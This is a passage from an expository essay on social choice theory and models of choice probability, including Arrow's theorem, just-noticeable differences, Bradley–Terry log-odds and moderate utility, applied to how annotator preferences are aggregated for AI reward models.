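Roberts defends the Borda count, which also violates independence, as an estimate made with little information. Someone who wants to maximise total utility but knows only people's rankings has no reason to expect a larger utility gap between one pair of neighbouring options than between another. Treating all these gaps as equal gives the Borda count. Similar reasoning supports the 0-to-1 scale if we know nothing about how people's utility ranges compare.

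Such estimates can be badly wrong when we know more about the people. Pearce (2021), in *Individual and Social Welfare*, imagines five young children and two options. Four children prefer x, which lets them choose 1,001 toys each instead of 1,000. The fifth has a fatal illness and will get treatment only under y. Pearce uses the example to show that rankings leave out what matters most, but normalised cardinal utilities leave it out too. With only two options, relative utilitarianism scores each person's preferred option 1 and the other 0, so it always reduces to majority voting, and here x wins by four to one.

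### Does giving up independence avoid comparing people?

Early on, Arrow interpreted his theorem to mean that, without interpersonal comparisons, satisfactory methods of ranking options for a group are either dictatorial or imposed from outside. Sen's work encouraged the same view, and by the 1970s many theorists held that a group needs either interpersonal comparisons or a dictator.

Relative utilitarianism appears to refute this, since it works when each person's utility is on a separate scale. Dhillon and Mertens, who first derived the rule from axioms in 1999, said their theorem disproved the old conclusion. In a 2004 survey, Marc Fleurbaey and Peter Hammond suggested that the most promising way out of Arrow's result may be to give up independence, and that comparable utilities are welcome but not essential. According to Baccelli, most social choice theorists now take this position.

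Baccelli replies that giving up independence helps only because it allows interpersonal comparisons again. Person 1's utility for B is 60% of the way from C to A, and person 2's utility for A is 50% of the way from C to B. These percentages are the same on every permitted scale, so we can compare them between people, as relative utilitarianism does, without assuming common units. Independence would prevent us from using them to rank A and B, because they also depend on C.

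The Borda count compares the number of options that each person ranks below a given one. Baccelli accepts that this is not a comparison of welfare, and so revises the old claim: avoiding Arrow's result requires comparing either people's welfare or some other personal information, such as ranks.

Fleurbaey and Hammond had already considered a claim of this kind and thought it might not be very profound, because even choosing a dictator involves comparing something. Baccelli replies that these rules depend on the comparisons. If a rule may use people's 0-to-1 scores but may not compare them between people, its ranking of x and y must stay the same when each person's two scores are changed separately in any way that preserves their order. Then only the order of the two scores matters. Normalising never changes that order, so Arrow's independence condition and his impossibility result apply again.

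The dispute is partly about what should count as an interpersonal comparison. Baccelli's argument shows that anyone who uses the 0-to-1 scale to settle a disagreement is treating one person's full range as equal to another's, whether or not there is evidence for this. The argument does not establish that the scale measures how much people's gains matter.

Pearce makes a stronger case for using information about other options. The argument concerns an observer who is uncertain how people experience the options, maximises expected utility, respects unanimous preferences and treats everyone alike. After learning everyone's rankings, this observer can always rank the options for the group. Arrow's theorem implies that the observer's method must violate independence. Pearce concludes that the information independence excludes is always valuable to such an observer. But this doesn't establish how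 to use that information, which depends on what the observer believes about the people and how they weigh everyone's interests.

Baccelli also describes a way to keep independence without assuming comparable units. If every utility is positive and has a meaningful zero, only each person's unit is arbitrary, and we can multiply people's utilities instead of adding them. In the example, A scores 10 × 5 = 50 and B scores 6 × 10 = 60. Doubling person 1's utilities doubles both products, so B still wins, and C has no influence on the comparison. Sen's proof fails here because it has to match two utilities at once, and changing the unit alone cannot do that.

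This method still compares people, since it weighs the ratio between person 1's utilities against the ratio between person 2's. It also needs a fixed zero, which utilities derived from gambles don't have. Zermelo's strengths are positive and fixed except for an arbitrary multiplier, so the method could use them if noise can serve as a common unit. Multiplying people's strengths is then the same as adding their log-odds.

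### Doubts about the framework

Roberts argues that Sen's solution depends on more information than it seems to. Suppose we can rank different people's utility gains and losses by size but can't put numbers on them. Person 1 gains from choosing A over B, while persons 2 and 3 lose. Person 1's gain is larger than either loss, and person 2 loses more than person 3. If the gain is 10 and the losses are 4 and 3, A has the higher total. If the gain is 5 and the losses are still 4 and 3, B does. The ranking is the same in both cases, so it doesn't determine which option has the higher total.

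Roberts proves that if independence limits us to the order of people's utility differences between the two options we are ranking, the only rule that meets Arrow's other conditions adds the utilities of two particular people and ignores everyone else. For a society of millions, this is hardly better than a dictatorship. The rule works for two people because the larger difference always decides which option has the higher total.

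Numerical utilities avoid the problem by drawing on other options. Suppose that choosing A over B means a loss of 4 for person 2 and 3 for person 3, and that person 2 prefers another option, D, to B by 3, the same amount that person 3 loses. Person 2 then prefers D to A by 7, which equals the two losses combined. Comparing this difference with person 1's gain shows whether A or B has the higher total. So even ordinary utilitarianism, which formally satisfies independence, may need other options to establish the numbers it adds.

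Comparable units also leave little room for concern about inequality, even if everyone has the same zero. Suppose we judge utilities of 10 and 10 for two people to be as good as 8 and 14. Halving all four numbers and adding 5 leaves the information the same, so we must also judge 10 and 10 to be as good as 9 and 12. Doubling the original numbers and subtracting 10 shows that 10 and 10 must also be as good as 6 and 18. We therefore cannot become more averse to inequality as it grows.

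Morreau and Weymark trace such restrictions to a confusion between changes in people's lives and changes in the scale. Suppose utility is life expectancy in years, and 25 years is the minimum acceptable. One policy gives two people 40 and 70 years, and another gives each of them 50. Nobody is below the minimum under either policy, so we choose the first for its higher total. If all these lifespans halve, the first policy gives 20 and 35 years and the second gives 25 each. The first policy now leaves one person below the minimum, so we choose the second.

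If every lifespan is halved but measured in half-years, the numbers are again 40 and 70 under the first policy and 50 each under the second. Sen's version of independence requires the same choice whenever the numbers are the same, even though people now live half as long. Morreau and Weymark therefore make the scale part of the rule's input and apply independence only when the scale stays the same. This allows many more rules, but somebody still has to specify what the numbers mean for each person.

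We may not need an exact common unit to rank some options. Sen observed that, without measuring either amount precisely, we can be confident that Nero gained less from the burning of Rome than all the other Romans lost. In the example with two people, choosing A over B gives person 1 a gain of 4 and person 2 a loss of 5, so A has the higher total only if person 1's unit is worth more than 1.25 of person 2's. If we know that neither unit is worth more than 1.2 times the other, B has the higher total. If we know only that neither is worth more than twice the other, Sen's approach leaves A and B unranked. Roberts suggests assigning probabilities to the possible ratios and ranking the options only when most of the probability is on ratios that favour one of them.

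## Can the noise in choices give different people a common unit?

Utilities have an arbitrary unit, but choice probabilities don't, so log-odds could provide the common unit that separate cardinal utilities lack.

### Adding up log-odds

Suppose each person's choices fit Luce's model, with every probability strictly between 0 and 1. Person i's log-odds of choosing x over y are then a difference in utility, measured in units of that person's noise:

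Lᵢ(x, y) = ln(pᵢ(x, y) / pᵢ(y, x)) = uᵢ(x) − uᵢ(y).

Let the group rank x above y when the sum of everyone's log-odds is positive, and tie them when it is zero. Four properties follow from the definitions:

- The group ranking is complete and transitive, because the sum equals U(x) − U(y), where U adds up everyone's utilities, so a single number ranks all the options.
- If everybody chooses x over y more than half the time, every term in the sum is positive, so the group ranks x above y.
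- Nobody is a dictator, because however strongly one person's log-odds favour x, another person's can favour y by more.
- The ranking of x and y depends only on people's choice probabilities for that pair.

If everyone chose once between x and y, independently, the product of their individual odds of choosing x over y would equal the probability that they all choose x divided by the probability that they all choose y. The rule's sum of log-odds is the logarithm of that ratio.

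Arrow's theorem does not rule this out, because the rule uses how often people choose x over y, not only which they prefer. Baccelli notes that Arrow's independence condition is equivalent to the combination of Sen's restated independence condition and ordinal non-comparability. Summed log-odds satisfy Sen's condition but violate ordinal non-comparability. Sen's theorem does not apply either. Its proof treats a person's utilities of 10 and 0 as equivalent to 0.6 and 0.5, but with a noise scale of 1, the person would choose the higher-utility option 99.995% of the time in the first case and 52.5% of the time in the second.

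### One consistent person against two others

Suppose person 1 chooses A over B 99% of the time, and persons 2 and 3 each choose A 20% of the time. The majority prefers B, and A wins only 46.3% of the pooled comparisons. But person 1's log-odds of choosing A are 4.60 and the others' are −1.39 each, so adding them gives 1.82, which ranks A above B for the group. If each person chose once, all three choosing A would be about six times as likely as all three choosing B.

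Suppose person 1's noise scale is only a third of the others'. To express everyone's utility differences in the same unit, we divide person 1's log-odds by three, which gives 1.53. The other two people's log-odds still sum to −2.77, so the total is −1.24 and B wins. Person 1 cares only slightly more about the choice than either of the others, but answers much more consistently. B has the higher total whenever person 1's noise scale is less than about 60% of the others'.

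We could not learn whether to make this correction by collecting more comparisons, because choices depend only on the ratio of utility to noise. We could estimate the relative noise scales if we knew that the difference between two options mattered equally to all three people. But knowing that would require an interpersonal comparison, which is what we hoped to get from the noise.

The group ranking can also depend on the link function. If we add a fourth person who chooses A 20% of the time, the log-odds sum to 0.44, so A still wins. Under Thurstone's model with equal spreads, z-scores replace log-odds and sum to −0.20, so B wins. The results differ because the utility gap implied by a 99% choice is a larger multiple of the gap implied by an 80% choice under the logistic curve than under the normal curve. Comparisons with other options could show which curve fits each person better, but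 the choices between A and B alone cannot.

### Just-noticeable differences as units of welfare

Long before anyone trained a reward model, economists proposed the just-noticeable difference, or jnd, as a common unit. A jnd is the smallest difference that a person detects with a set probability, often 75%. With a 75% threshold, one jnd in the Bradley–Terry model equals log-odds of 1.10 for every person. Dividing everyone's log-odds by 1.10 therefore converts them into jnds without changing the group ranking. Person 1 prefers A by 4.18 jnds, and persons 2 and 3 each prefer B by 1.26.

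The economist Francis Edgeworth proposed a common unit in *Mathematical Psychics* (1881). He measured pleasure by its intensity and duration, and took the smallest perceptible increase in each as its unit. A group's total also depends on how many people feel the pleasure, and he held that each person who experiences one unit of intensity for one unit of time should "count for one". Edgeworth wrote that just-perceivable increments "of all pleasures for all persons, are equateable".

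Edgeworth called the equality of just-noticeable differences (jnds) "a first principle incapable of proof", and compared it to the assumption in probability theory that events are equally likely if we cannot tell them apart. Even for one person, jnds need not all feel equally large. Dzhafarov and Colonius, in their work on Gustav Fechner's theory of sensation, note that psychologists call the assumption that they do "Fechner's postulate". Edgeworth's principle also assumes that one person's jnd matters as much as another's.

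Leo Goodman and Harry Markowitz proposed basing interpersonal comparisons on just-noticeable differences in 1952, and Luce and Raiffa criticised the approach in 1957. Ng (1975), in *Bentham or Bergson?*, tried to derive Edgeworth's principle from the weaker assumption that, roughly, social welfare rises if at least half the people noticeably prefer a change and nobody noticeably opposes it.

Ng sketches the proof in *Welfare Economics and Interpersonal Utility Comparisons*, and four people are enough to illustrate it. Let each person's unit be the largest change in utility they cannot notice. If persons 1 and 2 gain slightly more than one unit and the others lose no more than one, the assumption implies welfare rises. If persons 3 and 4 lose slightly more than one unit and the others gain no more than one, welfare falls. If welfare changes continuously, it must therefore stay the same when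 two people gain exactly one unit and the other two lose exactly one. The table shows two such changes in a row.

| | Person 1 | Person 2 | Person 3 | Person 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First change | +1 | +1 | −1 | −1 |
| Second change | +1 | −1 | +1 | −1 |
| Combined effect | +2 | 0 | 0 | −2 |

Neither change affects social welfare, so person 1's gain of two units exactly offsets person 4's loss of two. The argument works for any two people, so social welfare depends on the sum of utilities measured in these units.

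### Argenziano and Gilboa's theorem

Argenziano and Gilboa (2018), in *Perception-Theoretic Foundations of Weighted Utilitarianism*, derive the same rule without counting majorities. Their model of individual preferences comes from Luce, who pointed out in 1956 that a coffee drinker cannot taste the difference one grain of sugar makes. The drinker is indifferent between n grains and n + 1 for every n, but not between no sugar and a spoonful. So indifference is not transitive, and Luce modelled it with a threshold. Person i prefers x to y only if

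uᵢ(x) − uᵢ(y) > δᵢ,

where δᵢ is person i's jnd on the utility scale.

The threshold makes utility almost cardinal. Suppose x is between four and five just-noticeable differences (jnds) above y, and y is between one and two jnds above z. Every utility function that represents these preferences with the same threshold must agree on those ranges, so the step from y to x is larger than the step from z to y. But within a single jnd, the utility function can take any increasing shape.

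Argenziano and Gilboa assume that society also has a threshold, δ₀, below which differences don't matter to it. Their main axiom, Consistency, requires that when only one person's bundle of goods changes, society prefers the change exactly when that person does.

The additive rule follows from increasing one person's utility by exactly one jnd. Any smaller increase makes no difference to that person or to society, and any larger one makes both prefer the change. By continuity, an increase of exactly one jnd must raise society's utility u₀ by exactly δ₀, whoever receives it and whatever the others have. For allocations that differ by whole numbers of jnds for each person, society's utility must therefore be

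u₀(x) = c + Σ (δ₀ / δᵢ) uᵢ(xᵢ),

where xᵢ is person i's bundle and c is a constant. Each person's weight is the inverse of their jnd. Ng points out that this is the same result as in 1975, although Ng calls the rule unweighted and Argenziano and Gilboa call it weighted. The weights disappear if we measure everyone's utility in jnds from the start.

Consistency makes two requirements, and most of the result comes from the second, less obvious one. The first is that society agrees with the affected person whenever that person has a strict preference. With this requirement alone, society could still count one person's jnds double, or use a formula that doesn't add utilities at all. The second is that society is indifferent whenever the affected person is. Society therefore cannot be more sensitive to a change than the person it affects, which prevents it from giving anyone's jnds extra weight.

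Argenziano and Gilboa acknowledge that the axiom implicitly equates different people's jnds. Even without the axiom, they think that if person 1 prefers x to y by two jnds and person 2 prefers y to x by one, it makes sense to say that person 1's preference is stronger. But they add that society need not prefer x, since a social welfare function could give person 2 more weight. A draft of *Weighted Utilitarianism, Edgeworth, and the Market* claims that weighted utilitarianism "cannot be dismissed as meaningless", and argues separately that it is a good rule. Choice data can support the first claim, but the second needs a moral premise.

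The theorem also assumes a different setting from Arrow's, in which people consume continuously divisible goods and, for every bundle, some other bundle is noticeably better and another noticeably worse. Ng adds that Consistency is compelling only if people care solely about their own bundles and nothing else about society varies. Arrow's options describe society as a whole, including public services and statues, so changing an option can affect everyone. The same problem arises when developers train one AI model for many users, because they cannot change the model's response for one person without changing it for others.

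Ng suggests holding other people's utilities fixed instead of their bundles. The theorem then applies to public decisions too. But choice data alone may no longer be enough, because we would have to know when a change leaves everyone else's utility the same.

### Transfers too small to notice

Argenziano and Gilboa object that Ng's majority assumption allows society to impose losses on people as long as they don't notice. If one of two people loses a cent without noticing and the other notices gaining a cent, the assumption requires society to approve. They think such a scheme feels deceptive. Consistency doesn't apply to the scheme, because more than one person's bundle changes.

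Ng replies that their formula would approve the same transfer if we used it to evaluate policies. They had also considered taking a cent from each of many people to make one person rich. Ng's assumption does not require society to approve this, since fewer than half the people would noticeably gain.

A sum of log-odds includes losses that people rarely notice. Suppose a change brings a gain of 4.60 to one person and a loss of 0.01 to each of a thousand others. Each of the thousand would vote against it only 50.25% of the time, but their losses add up to 10, which outweighs the gain. A rule that ignored every loss smaller than one just-noticeable difference (jnd) would approve the change. Approving enough such changes, with a different recipient each time, could leave everybody worse off.

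### Does finer discrimination mean greater welfare?

The case for using jnds as a common unit relies on examples where they seem to track need. *Weighted Utilitarianism, Edgeworth, and the Market* (Argenziano and Gilboa, 2016) gives the example of two professors who want the same parking space. Frank uses a wheelchair and Ted can walk, so Frank notices extra distance more than Ted does. Counting jnds therefore favours giving Frank the space. It also favours progressive taxes, because someone who spends $500 a day would hardly notice another dollar, while the same dollar buys bread for a starving person.

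The method also handles Pearce's example better than relative utilitarianism, under which four children's extra toys outweighed a fifth child's medical treatment. One more toy on top of 1,000 is probably worth less than one jnd, while many jnds separate treatment from death, so counting jnds favours the treatment.

In these examples, though, we already know who has more at stake. A person's jnd in metres depends on how much of a burden each metre is to them and on how finely they distinguish burdens. Frank may notice a shorter distance because moving around is harder for him, or because he pays closer attention. Only the first reason supports giving him the space, but his jnd is the same in both cases.

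Argenziano and Gilboa give another example in which a person's ability to tell options apart changes but their preferences don't. Someone who wants as little sugar as possible in their coffee may be unable to distinguish two similar amounts by taste. With a kitchen scale, they could always choose the smaller amount. If two people with identical tastes disagreed with a third about sugar, giving one of the two a scale would increase that person's weight in the summed log-odds, although the coffee would taste the same.

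Argenziano and Gilboa also consider a wine connoisseur who notices many differences between an excellent bottle and an ordinary one, and a layperson who notices hardly any. Edgeworth's rule gives the excellent bottle to the connoisseur, which is troubling because the connoisseur may have developed a refined taste only by being rich enough to drink good wine. Argenziano and Gilboa reply that the layperson could learn to appreciate it too, so society might gain more jnds over time by sharing the good wine now. In their two-period model, people who drink some good wine in the first period become more sensitive to it in the second.

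Whether this reply works depends on how much wine there is. Suppose that in their model, drinking w bottles of good wine gives a person k · ln(1 + w) jnds. The connoisseur's k is always 3, while the layperson's starts at 0 and rises towards 3 with experience. If there are ten bottles in each period, giving them all to the connoisseur produces 14.4 jnds. Giving the layperson one bottle in the first period and dividing the second period's bottles optimally produces 15.8. But if there are only two bottles in each period, giving them all to the connoisseur produces the highest total. More periods would strengthen the case for sharing, but a layperson who could never acquire the taste would still get none.

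Edgeworth accepted such unequal results. He concluded that people with a greater capacity for pleasure should receive more resources, except in a famine, when shares should be equal regardless of capacity. He also believed that this capacity rises with evolution, and argued that, in principle, people below some level of capacity should have no children. These conclusions rest on further assumptions, such as his views about heredity, but they show how much can depend on treating sensitivity as a measure of welfare.

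For practical policy, Argenziano and Gilboa suggest using characteristics such as health and age as proxies, rather than measuring everyone's jnds. This would exclude differences in attention, but somebody would have to choose the proxies, and that choice would reflect existing beliefs about whose gains matter more.

### Careful annotators get more weight

When developers add annotators' log-odds, an annotator whose noise scale is half as large as another's counts twice as much. Annotators who are tired or in a hurry lose influence, and someone who answers at random has none. Giving consistent annotators extra weight makes sense if everyone is trying to judge the same fact, such as which answer has fewer arithmetic errors. It is harder to defend when annotators want different things.

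Consistency might also vary for reasons unrelated to stakes. In the Pell Grant example, equal noise scales give average log-odds of 1.2 in favour of mentioning the grant. The low-income students, the 20% who gained 10 from it, might be less familiar with financial aid and find the answers harder to judge. If their noise scale were three times as large as the other students', their log-odds would fall to 3.3 and the average would be −0.13. Under the rule, the grant would then go unmentioned, even though no student's gain or loss had changed.

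Annotators could also gain influence by pretending to be certain. Someone who would honestly choose A 60% of the time has log-odds of 0.41. If they instead chose A in all of 100 comparisons, and the developers added half a win to each side to keep the estimate finite, the estimated log-odds would be 5.3, about thirteen times as high. A majority vote would count this person once either way.

### Cycles and certainty

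The group ranking is transitive only because each person's log-odds for A over B and for B over C sum to their log-odds for A over C. Suppose annotator 1 chooses A over B, B over C and A over C 73% of the time each, so the log-odds are 0.99 for every pair. These choices have a consistent order but don't fit Luce's model. Annotator 2's choices fit the model but have the opposite order, with B chosen over A 65% of the time, C over B 65% and C over A 77.5%.

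| | A over B | B over C | A over C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Annotator 1 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Annotator 2 | −0.62 | −0.62 | −1.24 |
| Sum | 0.38 | 0.38 | −0.24 |

The group ranks A above B, B above C and C above A, although neither annotator's preferences form a cycle. Developers could prevent this by fitting Bradley–Terry utilities to each annotator's choices and adding those utilities. But this would give up independence, because the fit also has to account for the comparisons with C, which changes annotator 1's fitted difference between A and B from 0.99 to 0.68.

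Near-certain choices have a very large effect on the total. A person who chooses A 99% of the time outweighs three people who each choose it 20% of the time, and one who chooses it 99.99% of the time outweighs six. Yet a hundred comparisons are hardly enough to distinguish 99% from 99.99%, since even a person who chooses A 99% of the time has about a one-in-three chance of never choosing B. If developers again add half a win to each side, one mistaken click in a hundred comparisons lowers an otherwise consistent annotator's estimated log-odds of choosing A from 5.3 to 4.2.

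If someone always chooses A over B, we can still get a finite distance between A and B by finding intermediate options that the person sometimes confuses and counting the just-noticeable differences (jnds) from one to the next. Such options always exist in Argenziano and Gilboa's setting, where goods are divisible, but there may be none between two given AI responses. The method also makes the distance between A and B depend on other options, as Roberts observed of ordinary utilitarianism.

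The log-odds rule also needs people to be at least slightly inconsistent. If everyone's noise scale halves, all the log-odds double and the group ranking stays the same. But if the noise disappears, each person always chooses the same option from any pair they are not indifferent about, and the log-odds become infinite. The probabilities then give only each person's ranking, so Arrow's theorem applies again.

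## Does choosing more consistently mean caring more?

Comparing annotators by their log-odds required an assumption about whether their noise scales match. Using one annotator's log-odds to measure preference intensity assumes that this person answers most consistently on the pairs where the difference matters most to them.

### Evidence and error

People who compare two weights make fewer mistakes when the weights differ more. If choosing between two responses works the same way, an annotator will choose the worse response less often when it is much worse, and we can infer how much the responses differ from how often the annotator makes mistakes.

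*Multinomial logit processes and preference discovery* (Cerreia-Vioglio, Maccheroni and colleagues, 2021) gives an example where this works. A person chooses one of four QR codes and receives a euro for each black square in it. The codes have 441 squares each, of which 229, 232, 242 and 248 are black, respectively. With unlimited time, the person counts the squares and always takes the code with 248. With no time, the choice depends only on what catches the eye. With a few seconds, the person might look at four random squares in each code and choose the code with the most black squares in that sample.

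Suppose the person compares two codes in this way and tosses a coin if the samples tie. The person then chooses 248 black squares over 242 about 51.5% of the time, and 248 over 229 about 54.7% of the time. The larger gap is worth about three times as many euros and moves the frequency about three times as far from 50%.

Models of evidence accumulation derive the logistic curve from a similar process. Suppose someone comparing A with B takes in one piece of evidence after another, each favouring A with probability q, and stops when one option leads by k pieces. Every sequence that ends with A ahead has a mirror image that ends with B ahead, in which each piece of evidence points the other way. The original contains k more pieces for A than for B, so it is (q/(1 − q))^k times as likely as its mirror image. The log-odds of choosing A are therefore

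k · ln(q/(1 − q)).

Suppose a person considers evidence one piece at a time, each piece favors A over B with probability q, and the person chooses once one option leads by k pieces. With q at 60% and k at 4, the person chooses A 84% of the time. If the log-odds that a piece of evidence favors A are proportional to the utility difference between A and B, so are the log-odds of choosing A, as the Bradley–Terry model requires. Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues combine a continuous version of this process with a random search through the menu, and show that choices among several options then approximately follow Luce's formula.

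Their model also allows for time pressure and for initial bias. After t seconds of thought, the log-odds of choosing a over b are

(u(a) − u(b)) / λ(t) + α(a) − α(b),

where λ(t) is the noise scale, which falls as the person has longer to think, and α is a bias that exists before any thought. Only the part of the log-odds that deliberation adds counts as evidence. For example, suppose an annotator who has read nothing picks the longer response 60% of the time, and after reading picks it 73% of the time. The log-odds rise from 0.41 to 0.99, so reading contributed 0.59. If the shorter response had won 73% of the time, reading would have contributed 1.40. A standard Bradley–Terry fit would give the preferred response a lead of 0.99 in both cases.

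Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues link evidence to intensity by assuming that a person prefers a to b more intensely than c to d exactly when deliberation produces more evidence for a over b than for c over d. They call this "a key revelation assumption". In their model, the utility difference between two options represents the intensity of the preference, and the absolute size of that difference is also the ease of comparing them, so a comparison can be easy only if the preference is intense.

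The QR codes satisfy this assumption because each black square adds a euro to a code's value and is also evidence of that value. If each square paid a cent instead, someone who still looked at four squares per code would make the same mistakes, with a hundredth of the money at stake. If squares paid a euro but the totals appeared under the codes, the person would always choose 248 squares over 247 and gain one euro. Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues point out that when someone knows the value of every option, their choices reveal only a ranking, however much the intensity of their preferences varies.

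### A pony, two bicycles and a spelling mistake

In a letter to Luce, the statistician Leonard Savage described a case where the ease of a choice doesn't match the strength of the preference. A boy can have a pony, a plain bicycle or a better version of the same bicycle. In one retelling, the only improvement is a small extra such as a bell. The boy wavers between the pony and the plain bicycle, leaning slightly towards the pony. He also wavers between the pony and the better bicycle, leaning slightly towards the bicycle. But he chooses the better bicycle over the plain one without hesitation.

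Suppose "leaning slightly" means choosing an option 52% of the time, which gives log-odds of 0.08. The Bradley–Terry model adds the log-odds of the two steps and predicts that the boy will choose the better bicycle over the plain one 54% of the time, but he almost always does. If we instead start from him choosing the better bicycle over the plain one 99% of the time, the bell is worth 4.60. The pony is worth only 0.08 more than the plain bicycle, so the model predicts that he will choose the bicycle with the bell over the pony 98.9% of the time, even though adding a bell doesn't end his hesitation.

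Luce and Suppes discussed the example at length in 1965 and, according to Baccelli and Mongin, admitted that they could not fully accommodate it.

Whitfill and Slocum (2025), in *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*, apply a similar objection to AI training. They compare two improvements to a response. One corrects an obvious spelling error, and the other replaces dangerously wrong medical advice with accurate information. Annotators would choose the improved response nearly 100% of the time in both cases, so the Bradley–Terry model would treat the improvements as equally important.

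The medical correction might not have the higher log-odds even if we could measure frequencies so close to 100%, so a defender of the evidence model cannot assume that it would. Checking medical advice takes more knowledge and time than spotting a spelling error. After five seconds, an annotator might choose the corrected spelling 99% of the time and the correct medical advice only 70% of the time. If longer study reversed this order, the choices would violate a condition that Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues call Intensity Consistency, which requires the order of the evidence for different pairs to stay the same as people get more time. If the order never reversed, the model would fit, but it would imply that the annotator cares more about spelling.

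Frequencies near 50% can mislead too. Suppose a user asks whether to keep a dying parent on life support, and an annotator compares an answer that recommends continuing with one that recommends stopping. If the annotator chooses each answer half the time on repeated occasions, the Bradley–Terry model gives the two answers equal rewards, as it would for two unimportant poems chosen equally often. Equal rewards would be correct if the reasons on each side balanced exactly, because preference intensity depends on the difference between the options, not on how serious the subject is. But one answer may be much better by the annotator's own values, even though the annotator cannot work out which.

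A 1958 example by the economist Nicholas Georgescu-Roegen suggests how to check whether an annotator who splits evenly between two answers is indifferent. We can improve one answer slightly, for example by adding a useful phone number. An annotator who valued the original answers equally should now choose the improved answer over its rival as reliably as over its earlier version. If the annotator always chooses the improved answer over its earlier version but still splits almost evenly between it and the rival, the original split was not simple indifference.

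### Moderate utility

The pony and the spelling mistake both suggest that choice frequencies depend on ease of comparison as well as on utility. He and Natenzon, in *Moderate Utility*, study a model that separates the two, using a formula that the psychologist Henry Halff proposed in 1976:

p(x, y) = F((u(x) − u(y)) / d(x, y)).

The distance d(x, y) measures how different x and y are, and so how hard they are to compare. It is the same in both directions, and going from x to z directly is never longer than going through y (the triangle inequality). Bradley–Terry is the special case in which F is logistic and every pair of different options has a distance of 1.

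The table shows how one annotator's choice frequencies could hide large differences in preference intensity. It uses a logistic F and invented utilities and distances.

| Pair of responses | Utility difference | Distance | Ratio | How often the annotator chooses the better response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With and without a spelling error | 0.5 | 0.1 | 5 | 99.3% |
| Accurate and dangerous medical advice | 50 | 10 | 5 | 99.3% |
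| Two forgettable poems | 0.08 | 1 | 0.08 | 52% |
| Two answers about life support | 8 | 100 | 0.08 | 52% |

The Bradley–Terry model would fit the ratios as rewards. It would make the spelling correction more than 60 times as important as choosing the better answer about life support, although correcting the spelling adds only a sixteenth as much utility.

Thurstone's full law already allowed for unequal distances, with d as the standard deviation of the difference between two impressions. This standard deviation is smaller when the impressions rise and fall together. The boy's impressions of the two bicycles would be highly correlated, because anything that makes him keener on cycling improves both. Suppose all three impressions have a standard deviation of 1, and his impression of the pony is independent of the others. The 52% frequencies then put the better bicycle 0.14 above the plain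 one. If the correlation between the bicycles is 0.998, he will choose the better one about 99% of the time. Case V rules out this explanation because it assumes that impressions are independent.

Another special case, elimination by aspects, describes what the boy might be thinking. The psychologist Amos Tversky developed this model, in which each option is a collection of features and each feature has a value. Features that two options share don't affect the choice between them. The probability of choosing x over y is the total value of the features that only x has, divided by the total value of the features that x and y don't share.

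Suppose the plain bicycle's features are worth 12, the pony's are worth 13, and the bell is worth 2. The pony shares no features with either bicycle. The boy chooses the pony over the plain bicycle with probability 13/25, or 52%, and the bicycle with the bell over the pony with probability 14/27, also about 52%. The two bicycles differ only in the bell, so he chooses the one that has it with probability 2/2, or 100%. He would still choose that bicycle every time if the bell were worth 0.002.

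Other models of similar options do not solve Savage's problem. *Random Choice as Behavioral Optimization* (Gul, Natenzon and Pesendorfer, 2014) considers a person choosing between a train and several buses that differ only in colour. Under its attribute rule, the person first picks an attribute, such as being a bus, and then picks one of the options that have it, so extra buses do not take choices away from the train. But if the two bicycles have one attribute to the same degree, worth 12, and the bell is an additional attribute worth 2, the rule predicts that the boy will choose the bicycle with the bell only 57% of the time, because he is equally likely to end up with either bicycle when he picks the shared attribute. To explain his certainty, a model has to treat the choice as easy because one bicycle is at least as good in every respect.

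Moderate utility is flexible, but it rules out some patterns of choice. If a person chooses A over B and B over C, each more than half the time, they must choose A over C at least as often as the less frequent of those two choices. By the triangle inequality, the distance from A to C is at most the sum of the other two distances. If it equaled that sum, the ratio for A and C would be a weighted average of the other two ratios. A shorter distance would make the ratio higher, so the ratio cannot be lower than both of the others.

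Junnan He and Paulo Natenzon prove that a slightly stricter version of this condition, called moderate transitivity, is all that the model implies about choices between pairs from a finite set. If A beats B 60% of the time and B beats C 80% of the time, moderate transitivity requires A to beat C more than 60% of the time, while strong stochastic transitivity requires at least 80%.

### Experiments on similarity and dominance

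Tversky and Edward Russo tested the effect of similarity in 1969 with a task that has a correct answer. As He and Natenzon recount, prison inmates in Michigan saw many pairs of rectangles and tried to pick the one with the larger area. Two of the rectangles had equal areas but different shapes, and when these were paired, the inmates chose each half the time. A third rectangle was slightly larger than both. Inmates picked it 85% of the time against the rectangle with a similar shape, but only 67% of the time against the one with a different shape.

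The difference in area was the same in both comparisons, but the log-odds were 1.73 for the rectangles with similar shapes and 0.71 for those with different shapes. If we interpreted the log-odds in a Bradley–Terry model as differences in area, the first difference would be more than twice as large as the second. These results are the clearest evidence that more consistent choices don't necessarily reflect larger differences, because anyone can measure the rectangles.

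Alireza Soltani, Benedetto De Martino and Colin Camerer found the same pattern in choices between gambles. Their 2012 experiment recorded thousands of choices by 21 male undergraduates at Caltech. For each student, they adjusted a high-risk gamble and a low-risk gamble until the student chose them about equally often. They then offered slightly altered versions of both alongside decoys, which were extra gambles designed to be clearly better or worse than one of the two.

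| Decoy | Chosen over the low-risk gamble | Chosen over the high-risk gamble |
|---|---|---|
| Better than the low-risk gamble in both prize and probability | 95% | 78% |
| Worse than the low-risk gamble in both prize and probability | 4% | 33% |

If the students valued the two original gambles equally, the better decoy was worth more than each by the same amount. The students chose much more consistently when one gamble dominated the other, meaning it was better in every respect. When they had to weigh a larger prize against a lower probability, they chose the less valuable gamble more often. The equality is inferred from the students' own choices, whereas the areas of the rectangles can be measured directly.

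The effect may not be limited to people. Amanda Lea and Michael Ryan played recorded mating calls to female túngara frogs. The calls differed in speed and in a measure of attractiveness. The frogs chose call B over A in 63% of trials and A over C in 84%. From these rates, Bradley–Terry predicts that they would choose B over C in 90% of trials, but they did so in only 69%. These figures combine the choices of many frogs, so differences between them could explain part of the shortfall.

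A 1992 review by Barbara Mellers and colleagues, which He and Natenzon quote, reports that choices frequently violate strong transitivity but often satisfy moderate transitivity. Any model in which choice frequencies depend only on utility differences must satisfy strong transitivity, so these violations are evidence against all such models, not just the logistic one.

Shubatt and Yang (2024), in *Tradeoffs and Comparison Complexity*, propose calculating ease of comparison from the options themselves. For goods with several features, they divide the absolute difference in total value by the sum of the absolute differences in value on each feature. The result is 1 if one option is at least as good on every feature, and it falls as advantages on some features cancel out disadvantages on others.

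One of their illustrations uses three phone plans:

- Plan X costs $11 a month plus $3.45 per gigabyte.
- Plan X′ costs $32 a month plus $1.60 per gigabyte.
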